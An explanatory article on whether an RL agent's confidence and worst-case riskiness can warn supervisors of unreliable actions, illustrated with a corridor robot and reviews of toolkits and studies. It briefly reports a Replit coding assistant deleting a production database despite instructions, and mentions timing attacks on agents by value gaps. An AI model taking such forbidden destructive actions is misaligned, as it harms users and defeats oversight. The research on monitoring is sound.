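# Confidence and worst-case riskiness as warning signs of unreliable actions in reinforcement-learning agents

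## How an agent chooses actions, and what counts as an unreliable one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Robot controllers and game-playing programs learn this way, and current language models partly do too. A trained agent acts at every step, even in situations unlike any it has met before. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), which describes a toolkit for inspecting trained agents, notes that nobody can tell from the model why it picked one action over another.

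At each step, the agent's network computes how strongly to favour each action, how much reward each action should bring, or both. A person supervising the agent can treat these numbers as a crude self-assessment, reading a strong preference as confidence and a large possible loss as danger. Neither reading is obviously sound. Testing them requires knowing where the numbers come from and what counts as a bad action.

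### A robot in a corridor

One example is a robot that must drive along a corridor to a charging dock. The corridor is two lanes wide, with a wall on one side and an unguarded drop on the other, and the dock spans the far end. The robot's position is the state. Its actions are to move forward, back, toward the wall or toward the drop. Rewards follow Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard practice task adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The robot loses 1 point for every step and 100 for going over the edge. The run ends when the robot reaches the dock or, in this version, when it falls.

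The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 (example from Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With γ = 0, the agent ignores everything past the next reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts three steps from the dock and drives straight there, receiving −1 per step, collects a discounted total of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71.

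A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent chooses each action a in state s. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, regardless of its policy, and follows the policy afterwards.

Suppose the policy is always to drive forward, and the robot is in the lane beside the drop, three steps from the dock. The state value V is −2.71, and so is the action value Q for driving forward. Moving to the wall lane uses a step and leaves the robot still three steps away, so its action value is −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44. Backing up has an action value of −4.10, and driving toward the drop has one of −100. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "advantage" for an action's value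 minus the state value. Moving toward the wall has an advantage of −0.73, and moving toward the drop has one of about −97.

These figures are exact only because the corridor is tiny. A real agent has to estimate them from experience, usually with a neural network. In Q-learning, a standard method, each observed step moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. When estimates contain errors, taking the maximum tends to pick overestimates, and François-Lavet and colleagues note that learned action values therefore tend to be too high.

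### From scores to probabilities

Many agents choose partly at random, with odds that depend on scores. The network outputs one unrestricted number per action, a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ)

Here τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the action with the highest score; as τ grows without limit, the probabilities become equal (*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) works through both limits). The scores can be action values, a common scheme that artint.info's *Learning to Act* describes. For the robot beside the drop, this gives:

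| Action | Action value | τ = 0.2 | τ = 1 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −2.71 | 97% | 58% | 30% |
| Toward the wall | −3.44 | 3% | 28% | 30% |
| Back | −4.10 | under 1% | 14% | 29% |
| Toward the drop | −100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 11% |

The estimated action values are the same in all three columns, and only the temperature changes. At a temperature of 0.2 the robot appears confident, at 1 it appears undecided, and at 100 it drives off the edge about one time in nine. An agent's confidence therefore depends partly on a setting the designer chose, so it makes little sense to compare the confidence of two agents with different temperatures.

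Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. According to McGill University's lecture notes *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), adding 1000 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. If all four actions in the table led to disaster but their scores differed by the same amounts, the percentages would be the same, so a policy can strongly favor one action even when every action is bad.

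Other ways of choosing at random discard even more information about the estimated values. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. Murphy compares this rule with softmax on a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the estimates are 9 and 1, ε-greedy gives the better action a probability of 0.95, and softmax gives it nearly 1. When the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9, ε-greedy still gives 0.95, but softmax gives only 0.55. Interpreting an agent's probabilities as a sign of doubt therefore requires knowing which rule produced them.

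### What different agents expose

*Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) sorts learning methods into value-based, policy-based and actor-critic. The type of method determines which numbers are available to inspect for signs of an unreliable action.

A value-based agent, such as the deep Q-network (DQN) that learned to play Atari games from the screen, estimates a value for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value. Subtracting the lowest value from the highest gives the estimated gap between the best and worst actions, in units of reward. Getting informative probabilities requires applying a softmax to the values and choosing its temperature.

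A policy-gradient agent adjusts its policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out well. Its logits are preferences, which, as a lecture from McGill University stresses, the agent stores instead of action-value estimates. A gap of 2 between two logits therefore does not mean two points of reward. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, learns only the policy. Actor-critic methods also learn a second function, the critic. According to Murphy's summary of popular algorithms, A2C's critic learns only the state value V(s), which measures how good the position is but does not evaluate the actions the agent did not take, while soft actor-critic learns a full Q(s,a).

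Two other families of agents provide more information. Model-based agents learn to predict the next state and reward, and distributional agents learn the distribution of possible returns for each action, while a DQN learns only the average. Sequeira and Gervasio built their toolkit to cover all of these, but they warn that each algorithm supports only some of its measures.

The numbers an agent exposes are not guaranteed to be reliable. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out that a DQN gives a single number for each action, with no estimate of that number's uncertainty. They add that policies from A2C and from PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, are provably overconfident on extreme inputs when they use a standard type of network.

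### Three meanings of "unreliable"

People who complain that an agent acted unreliably may have quite different faults in mind.

The mildest kind of unreliable action is one that is worse than the best action available. We measure how bad it is by the difference between the two action values. If the robot moves to the wall lane for no reason, it gives up 0.73 points and docks one step late, which is too minor a mistake to call a supervisor about.

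A more serious fault is an action that leads to failure of the whole task. Going over the edge does this at once, but failure can also build up from steps that each seem to do little harm. Backing up once is only 1.39 points worse than driving forward, but a robot with a twenty-move battery that keeps shuttling back and forth will run out of power before it reaches the dock. A robot can also fail without having chosen badly. If it has two moves of battery left and is three steps from the dock, every action ends in failure.

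An action can also be unreliable because it does serious or irreversible harm, even if the agent completes its task. The robot might push a toolbox over the edge onto somebody below and still dock on time. The reward function subtracts 1 point per step but nothing for pushing the toolbox, so even an accurate action value learned from those rewards cannot reflect the harm. A large penalty also doesn't necessarily represent irreversible harm. In Gymnasium's version of the cliff, a fall subtracts 100 points and returns the player to the start, and the game continues, whereas a fall could destroy a real robot.

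Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for agents that run on language models. An agent can cause harm beyond failing its task by changing data or causing irreversible side effects. One of their examples is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They measure how often an agent breaks its constraints separately from how severe the breaches are, and they leave both measures out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

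A warning signal may catch one of these faults and miss another. If the robot wavers between driving forward and moving toward the wall, that is a fair sign that it may pick the slightly worse option, but almost no sign that it will fall. A large gap between action values does indicate the danger of the drop, but not the danger to the person under the toolbox.

### Unfamiliar conditions and two kinds of uncertainty

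Suppose the robot learned on a dry floor that is now slick with oil. In the slippery variant of the cliff task, described in EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, the robot moves in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with equal probability. When it tries to drive forward beside the drop, it now goes over the edge one time in three. The true value of driving forward falls from −2.71 to below −33, but the network still outputs −2.71 if its weights stay fixed and its only input is the robot's position.

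Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it now meets. Charpentier and colleagues create it deliberately by perturbing what the agent observes, what its actions do or how the environment responds, and in the extreme case by giving it random states. Ideally, an agent's uncertainty would rise as conditions become less familiar, but often it does not. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models can be confidently wrong about data they did not meet in training.

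The oily floor also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, so the chance of lurching toward the drop is still one in three after a million steps on the oil. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces this uncertainty to random rewards, random transitions between states and the randomness of the policy itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. An estimate of the chance of lurching has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after 9 steps on the oil and about 1.6 after 900.

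*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats epistemic uncertainty as a guide to what an agent should explore, and aleatoric uncertainty as something to allow for wherever risk matters. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason for the robot's owner to collect more experience on oily floors, and aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to keep the robot in the wall lane. The two kinds can't be distinguished from a policy's probabilities alone. An even split between two actions may not reflect either kind, since the actions may just be equally good.

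### Scoring a warning signal

Researchers usually check separately whether a signal ranks bad cases above good ones and whether its values can be taken literally.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a signal scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a warning score might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three steps that ended in a fall, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on four that did not. The bad step has the higher score in eight of the twelve possible pairs of a bad step and a good one, so the AUROC is 0.67.

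A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the predicted events happen. In the standard example, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be right on 80 of them. They found that a large image classifier of the time was right much less often than its average confidence implied, although it was more accurate than an older, smaller network whose confidence matched its accuracy.

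Expected calibration error summarizes the mismatch between confidence and accuracy in one number. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. If 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, the gap is 0.15. If another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 26 are right, the gap is 0.05. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This number doesn't show that the larger group is overconfident and the smaller one underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) sets out to address this limitation.

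Good calibration does not imply good ranking. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports a confidence of 0.8 every time has a calibration error of zero, but its reports don't help identify the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar gap in practice when they asked 15 language models, working as agents, to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Ranking had improved on a set of simulated customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

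Calibration needs care when applied to a policy, because a policy's probabilities are the rates at which it chooses actions. If π gives driving forward a probability of 0.8, the robot will drive forward on about 80 of 100 visits to that spot. Unlike a classifier, which is trained on labelled right answers, the policy is trained on reward, and nothing in that training makes 0.8 the probability that driving forward is correct.

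### Two questions for a supervisor

Someone deciding whether to step in wants to know whether the agent has learned what to do and how much depends on its choice. Sequeira and Gervasio offer a measure aimed at each. Confidence is how strongly the policy concentrates on one action, and riskiness is the gap between the best action and the worst.

Confidence and worst-case riskiness flag different lanes of the corridor. At a temperature of 1, the robot in the wall lane, three steps from the dock, drives forward with a probability of only 45%, but its worst action is 1.39 points below its best. In the lane beside the drop, the probability is 58% and the gap is 97 points. A supervisor with limited attention would watch the robot beside the drop rather than by the wall, even at a temperature where the robot is fully confident beside the drop.

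## Confidence in the choice of action

Confidence requires the least extra computation of any warning signal, because an agent that chooses actions by probability already computes the probabilities. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) counts the extra tokens, or word fragments, that a language-model agent must process at each step to produce various signals. Probabilities and entropy need none. Asking the model whether its action is right takes 7,559 tokens for one of the models, or 33 if the system has stored the earlier context. Outsiders may not have access to a model's probabilities, so *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of failure in long tasks, covers only models with public weights.

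### Five measures

Suppose an agent's four actions have logits of 3.64, 2.39, 1.00 and 1.00, which a softmax at temperature 1 converts to probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses five measures computed from such logits and probabilities to decide when an agent should hand control to an expert. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and z stands for the logits.

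| Measure | Formula | Value here | More confident when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | p₁ | 0.70 | higher |
| Top-two margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.50 | higher |
| Entropy | H = −Σ p log p | 0.87 | lower |
| Highest logit | max z | 3.64 | higher |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z) | −4.00 | lower |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is 0 when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. For four actions the maximum is 1.39. Danesh and colleagues reverse the signs of entropy and energy so that a higher score always means more confidence. (Their main text and appendix disagree about the sign of energy, and the table follows the appendix.)

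The highest logit and the energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit in the example raises the highest logit to 13.64 and lowers the energy to −14, while the other three measures stay the same. In a value-based agent, the logits are action values, so a high level means high expected reward, not confidence in the choice of action. In a policy-gradient agent, training acts on the differences between logits, so their level has no set meaning.

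The choice of confidence measure often matters little. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.84 between average token probability and entropy at the points where a language-model agent called a tool. But measures can conflict. If the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the margin between the top two rises from 0.5 to 0.6, suggesting more confidence, while entropy rises from 0.87 to 0.94, suggesting less.

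### A scale from −1 to 1

IxDRL, the toolkit that Sequeira and Gervasio built at the research institute SRI International, divides entropy by its maximum and stretches the result onto a scale from −1 to 1:

J = H / log n  C = 1 − 2J

J is the normalised entropy, which Pielou introduced in 1966 to measure the diversity of biological collections. C is the toolkit's confidence score. In the example, J is 0.871/1.386 = 0.63, so C is −0.26.

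A 70% favourite therefore scores below zero, the middle of the scale. If the other three actions share the remaining probability equally, the favourite needs about 81% to reach zero. An even split between two actions, with the other two ruled out, has a normalised entropy of 0.5 and scores 0, so the toolkit rates it as more confident than the 70% favourite. The score also depends on how many actions the agent has. The same even split scores −1 if there are only two actions and +0.5 if there are sixteen, fourteen of which the agent never uses.

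*RLInspect* (2024), which describes a similar toolkit, defines confidence as 1 − J, so the 70% favourite scores 0.37. A supervisor who sets an alarm at "confidence below 0" in one tool or task can't use the same threshold in another.

### When actions are continuous

A robot joint can accept any torque within a range, so the policy can't list a probability for every possible torque. Instead, it usually outputs a mean and a standard deviation that define a bell curve for each motor. The entropy of a bell curve has no upper or lower limit. It is about 1.42 for a standard deviation of 1 and about −0.88 for a standard deviation of 0.1, and it changes if the designer measures torque in different units.

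*Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) deals with this by clipping entropy to between 0 and 10 and rescaling the result. For a single motor, this treats every standard deviation below 0.24 as complete confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio replace normalised entropy with a dispersion coefficient that Kostal and Marsalek proposed in 2010 for the timing of nerve impulses. They give no formula for it, so a score of −0.8 for an agent with continuous actions may not mean the same as −0.8 for one with four discrete actions.

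For some policies, measuring confidence in the choice of action is pointless. In the version of PPO that Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) study in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, the standard deviation for continuous actions does not depend on the state, so the entropy is the same at every step. Robot models that work from images and instructions do not all provide action probabilities. According to *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), OpenVLA turns movements into tokens with usable probabilities, but π₀ generates movements by a method that does not produce them.

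### From confidence to reliability

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the reasoning behind confidence as a warning. Their example is an agent commanding a group of units that meets a larger enemy force than it met in training. Its action probabilities may become more even, which they read as the agent not being sure what to do, and they suggest that it ask a person for help. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

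1. An agent that does not know what to do spreads its probabilities over several actions.
2. A spread-out distribution is therefore a sign of ignorance.
3. Ignorance comes before bad actions, so a supervisor should look when the distribution spreads.

The "therefore" is a mistake in logic. Even if ignorance always spread the probabilities, other things could spread them too.

*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) simply defines the probability that an action is correct as the probability that the policy gives it. The chance of error is then 1 − p₁, or 30% in the example. The paper also proves that this chance never exceeds 1 − exp(−H), which is 58% here, so low entropy guarantees a low chance of error. The proof is valid, but the guarantee depends entirely on the definition. A policy's probabilities are only the rates at which it chooses actions,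 which may differ from how often those actions are correct.

### Spread without ignorance

The simplest harmless cause of spread is a tie between equally good actions. If two routes to the charging dock are equally short, a robot that picks each half the time is never wrong. Bykovets and colleagues object to both the highest probability and entropy for this reason, because reinforcement learning often has no single correct action, unlike the classification tasks from which researchers borrowed these measures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to allow for ties. It assumes that a robot usually has a few distinct valid ways to proceed, and that in a successful run each movement it generates clearly belongs to one of them. Movements scattered between two good routes should then raise an alarm, but not if each movement clearly follows one route or the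 other.

Designers also spread probability across actions on purpose. As *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021) describes, many training methods maximise a weighted sum of reward and entropy so that every action keeps some chance of being selected. Designers set the weight on entropy, and Bykovets and colleagues point out that it shifts both measures. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the softmax policy from axioms about choice and concludes that including the entropy term is a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

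In the corridor, raising only the temperature lowers the robot's score beside the drop from 0.82 at a temperature of 0.2 to −0.37 at 1 and −0.91 at 100, on the toolkit's scale. An ε-greedy agent's score is even less useful for warnings because its entropy depends only on ε and the number of actions, as the code in *CoupVisor* (2026) shows. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent scores 0.50 everywhere, including beside the drop and by the wall.

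*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes a case in which the spread of action probabilities would work as a warning if training did not alter it. An agent descends a branching tree whose goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and it does not know which. The best policy without memory picks a side at random on the first level and keeps to that side afterwards, so it succeeds half the time. Its probabilities are spread only on the first level, where it does not know which way to go. If training forces some randomness everywhere, with a chance of at least β of a wrong turn on each later level, the chance of success over n levels is at most ½(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹. With β = 0.1 and 11 levels, the limit is 17%. The spread also no longer identifies the one decision the agent lacked the knowledge to make.

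### Ignorance without spread

A network's output probabilities can also be sharply peaked on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports an experiment in which thirty image classifiers of the same design learned to recognise objects such as those in the CIFAR-10 picture set, and then received photographs of house numbers. None had any basis for an answer, but their entropies varied considerably. How unsure a network appears on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on chance differences in training.

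Agents show the same problem. In *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (2019), a learner in a grid game becomes steadily more certain over training, though not necessarily about the right actions. *AlphaDiana* (2026) finds long runs with low entropy that end in wrong answers when language-model agents work on hard mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether or not the final answer was correct.

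When an agent reasons in words before acting, the probability it assigns to its chosen action can be a poor measure of its confidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes one move at a time. Any hesitation occurred during the reasoning, and by the end of it the probability of the token for the chosen move was close to 1, so they rejected that probability as a measure of uncertainty.

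They ran the model ten times on each maze instead and counted how often it chose each move. This gave better support to the idea that the model's choices vary more when it doesn't know the best move. As mazes became larger and more crowded with walls, the entropy of its choices rose and the share of optimal moves fell. Ties between equally good moves don't explain the result, because the model's choices also moved further from those of an ideal policy that divides its probability evenly among tied moves. But the comparison is between easy and hard mazes, so it doesn't show that a supervisor could pick out the bad moves within one maze. Ten runs per maze is also a lot of computation for a live alarm.

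The observation that confidence grows with skill has a similar gap. According to RLInspect's documentation, confidence should approach its maximum as training converges, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula for language models trained by reinforcement learning, R = −a exp(H) + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls. Both describe one agent at successive stages of training, and a fully trained agent may be confident nearly everywhere, including where it is wrong.

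### Three agents, 1,000 runs each

The pairing of confidence with riskiness comes from the SRI group. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas for both and apply them to a single agent that plays a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The 2023 toolkit extends the work to more kinds of agent and to seven measures in all. (For agents without action values, it computes riskiness from the policy's probabilities too, and the result usually resembles confidence.)

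For the 2023 study, Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately trained three agents to less than the best possible performance so that there would be weaknesses to find. One played the Atari game Breakout. Another controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. The third played the StarCraft task, where it had to destroy an enemy building. They ran each agent 1,000 times and computed the measures at every step.

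| Agent | Performance | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | mean reward 3,415, varying by only about 105 | −0.8 |
| Breakout | mean score 110, varying by about 143 | low |
| StarCraft | objective achieved in 36% of runs | about 0 |

The agent that performed best was thus among the least confident, and the one that failed in most of its runs was the most confident. Comparing scores across tasks is risky, especially since Hopper's score uses the continuous substitute. Still, anyone who ranked the agents' competence by their average confidence would get the order badly wrong.

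Sequeira and Gervasio explain Hopper's low score by looking at when it occurs. Confidence in the torque for the foot joint rises to about 0.3 as the robot prepares to jump and is lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. All torques have much the same result at that moment, so the policy has no reason to prefer one, and its low confidence does not mean that anything is going wrong. Another possible cause, which they do not discuss, is that they trained Hopper's policy with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards entropy and so adds randomness wherever this reduces reward only slightly.

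Mid-air hesitation shows why real ignorance need not lead to a bad action. Confidence does not measure whether a wrong action now would change the outcome, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* is the key question for a supervisor.

The StarCraft agent is a more encouraging example. It was usually very confident about how to use its aircraft, which could attack the enemy building almost unopposed. In one run, its confidence dropped suddenly at around step 85, when the aircraft turned away from the building to help ground troops in a fight. Sequeira and Gervasio consider this a possible mistake and propose retraining the agent to avoid it. But they found the episode by searching for unusual confidence values and then watching the replay. Such a search can find suggestive cases, but it doesn't count how many sudden drops were meaningless or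 how many mistakes happened without one.

The 2023 study did not test whether low confidence predicts errors or include human users. A 2020 paper by the same researchers tested video summaries on people, using agents that played the arcade game Frogger, but it measured whether viewers could judge an agent's general strengths and weaknesses. A step-by-step test would involve labeling each action good or bad and calculating how well confidence ranks good actions above bad ones.

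### Later tests

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the whole argument in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent kept running right, often jumping over the coin. They expected the unfamiliar layout to make the agent's action probabilities more even, and had an expert agent supply the action whenever one of five measures, including highest probability, highest logit and entropy, crossed a threshold taken from training.

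Asking for help raised the score under all five measures, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked after the mistake, when it reached the wall at the far right. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better. Further analysis suggested that the network's internal features did not represent the coin at all. If so, the coin's new position could not affect the output probabilities, and no formula applied to them could have fixed the problem.

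One game is weak evidence, and the failure in CoinRun is an unusually pure case of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. Danesh and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, compared 23 methods for deciding when to call an expert across 19 environments, from grid puzzles to simulated robot arms. Even the most successful methods came first in only three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Measures of confidence are therefore useful in some environments, but a designer can't assume that any of them will beat asking at random on a new task.

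*SAFE* (2025) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It finds that measures based on token probabilities and entropy also do poorly at separating failed runs from successful ones. Comparing several sampled movements works better, but drawing ten samples instead of one made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times.

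Danesh and colleagues also trained helper policies that, unlike a real supervisor, could practise under the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. They take this to mean that an agent trained only to act alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty.

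## Riskiness as the gap between the best and the worst action

Confidence leaves out what a wrong choice would cost. Riskiness, Sequeira and Gervasio's estimate of that cost, is the highest action value in the current state minus the lowest:

R(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Riskiness is measured in units of reward, so unlike a probability, it shows how serious a wrong action could be. The corridor robot loses 100 points if it falls, so its riskiness of 97 beside the drop is serious.

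Sequeira and Gervasio describe riskiness as the impact of the "worst-case scenario" at each step, but "worst" refers only to the choice of action. Each action's value is still an average over chance outcomes, which can obscure a rare disaster. An action that loses 1,000 points one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise has the same value, −10, as one that always loses 10. The formula also assumes that the agent makes only one mistake and then returns to its policy. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) accounts for several mistakes by measuring the loss from a run of random actions.

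Riskiness measures a difference, so it is low when all actions are equally bad. The robot three steps from the dock with two moves of battery left fails whatever it does, so its riskiness is close to zero. The gap can also be large without any danger if the best action is unusually good. Action values of (100, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −100) both give a riskiness of 100, but only the second set contains a disaster. In a small version of Pac-Man where the task was to eat, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the largest gaps right beside food, where few people would expect Pac-Man to need guidance. The gaps were large there because eating the food and walking away have very different values.

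### Where the measure came from

Clouse introduced the gap in 1990s work on apprenticeship learning and used it to approximate a learner's confidence, treating a learner whose action values were far apart as fairly sure what to do. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained program teach a novice to play Pac-Man or to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with a limit on how many times it could give advice. To save the advice for moments when a move could win or lose the game, they calculated the same gap from the teacher's action values. They argue that a fully trained teacher's gap indicates how important the state is more than it indicates confidence. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that the formula pessimistically assumes the student will take the worst action.

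In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues used a gap of this kind to time attacks on trained agents for moments when the choice of action seemed to matter most. In 2018, two groups proposed related measures for more helpful purposes.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) is about showing people the few situations in which a robot's choice really matters. It calls a state critical if acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally, and measures this by subtracting the average action value from the highest. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2018) defines criticality as how much the choice of action influences the return, and treats it as proportional to the variance of the optimal action values.

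The measures differ in how they treat the number of bad actions:

| Measure | One bad action: (5, 5, 5, −20) | Three bad actions: (5, −20, −20, −20) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 25 | 25 |
| Highest minus average | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Variance | 117 | 117 |

Only the average-based measure distinguishes a state where only one action fails from one where only one action succeeds. But it can be small even when one action is disastrous, if the many others are harmless. With seventeen actions worth 5 and one worth −20, the highest value is only 1.4 above the average, while riskiness is 25.

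Which measure is better depends on the mistakes the agent is likely to make. If it errs at random, the average is a sensible comparison. If an attacker controls it, or if it may confidently choose exactly the wrong action, the worst action matters more. A practical drawback of assuming the worst is that riskiness stays high for a car's whole journey along a straight, empty road, because the car can always swerve into a ditch. Spielberg and Azaria, who also discuss a car on a straight road, suggest giving more weight to plausible actions.

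A person supplied the criticality scores in these experiments, so no learned value gap was needed. In one game, a gun has a single bullet to fire at a moving target. Every state before the shot has a criticality of 1, and every state after it has a criticality of 0 because the agent can no longer change the result. The learner used these scores to decide how far ahead to look when updating its action values. It reached an average game score of zero after about 100 games, compared with about 1,400 for ordinary Q-learning. This is evidence that knowing which choices matter can speed up learning, but not that an agent's own estimates can identify those choices.

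The action values also depend on what the agent does after the mistake. Spielberg and Azaria's 2018 definition assumes optimal play afterwards. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does not specify the later policy. Suppose the corridor robot drives well in the wall lane but always steers over the edge from the lane beside the drop. Under this policy, one step toward the drop from the wall lane has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91, and the riskiness of the wall lane is 88. With optimal play afterwards, the riskiness is 1.39. Q-learning updates assume the best available action at the next step, so a Q-learning agent's gap would tend toward the lower figure even if the agent did not act well afterwards.

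*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) applies this idea to robots that learn by copying an expert, because the usual training method weights every demonstrated state equally, even though errors are easy to recover from in some states and ruin the task in others.

### The worst action is the least tested

Riskiness relies on an accurate value for the worst action, which a competent agent almost never takes. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a very simple example of the problem. An agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. It starts by estimating both at 0 and always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random if they are equal. If it tries the worse action first, that action's estimate rises above 0, so the agent never tries the better action, whose estimate stays at 0.

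The same process can hide a danger. Suppose four actions have true values of 5, 5, 5 and −20, and the agent again starts with estimates of 0. Three times out of four, it tries a harmless action first and keeps repeating it. It then has one estimate of 5 and three of 0, so its estimated riskiness is 5, although the true gap is 25. It would reach the same estimates if all four actions were worth 5.

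Taking some actions at random helps, but the worst action still gets little data. An ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 takes the action it rates highest 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The top-rated action therefore gets 37 times as much data as the worst one. If the outcomes of all actions are equally variable, the typical error in the worst action's estimated value is about six times as large as the error in the top-rated action's.

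Errors that make an action look too bad also tend to last longer than errors that make it look too good. An agent tends to take an action it overrates and discover the mistake, but if a few unlucky results make a harmless action look disastrous, the agent avoids it and may never learn that it is harmless. The agent's estimates can therefore include dangers that don't exist as well as miss real ones.

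With a neural network, the estimated value of an untried action can change because training on other actions and states changes the same weights. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) analyses agents that take an expert's suggested action whenever their critic rates it above their own. In those states, the agent gathers no new experience of its own choices, so the critic's values for them depend on old data and generalisation from elsewhere. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) describes a similar problem in learning from a fixed set of records. If the records rarely contain a course of action, its estimated value can be far off, and a learner may pick it only because that value is too high.

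The most serious failure occurs when the agent has not learned about a danger at all, since its action values can't reflect it. Huang and colleagues suggest that people check for such unlearned dangers before deploying a robot. For example, if a self-driving car's list of critical situations leaves out red lights, a buyer can refuse the car or prepare to take over at traffic lights.

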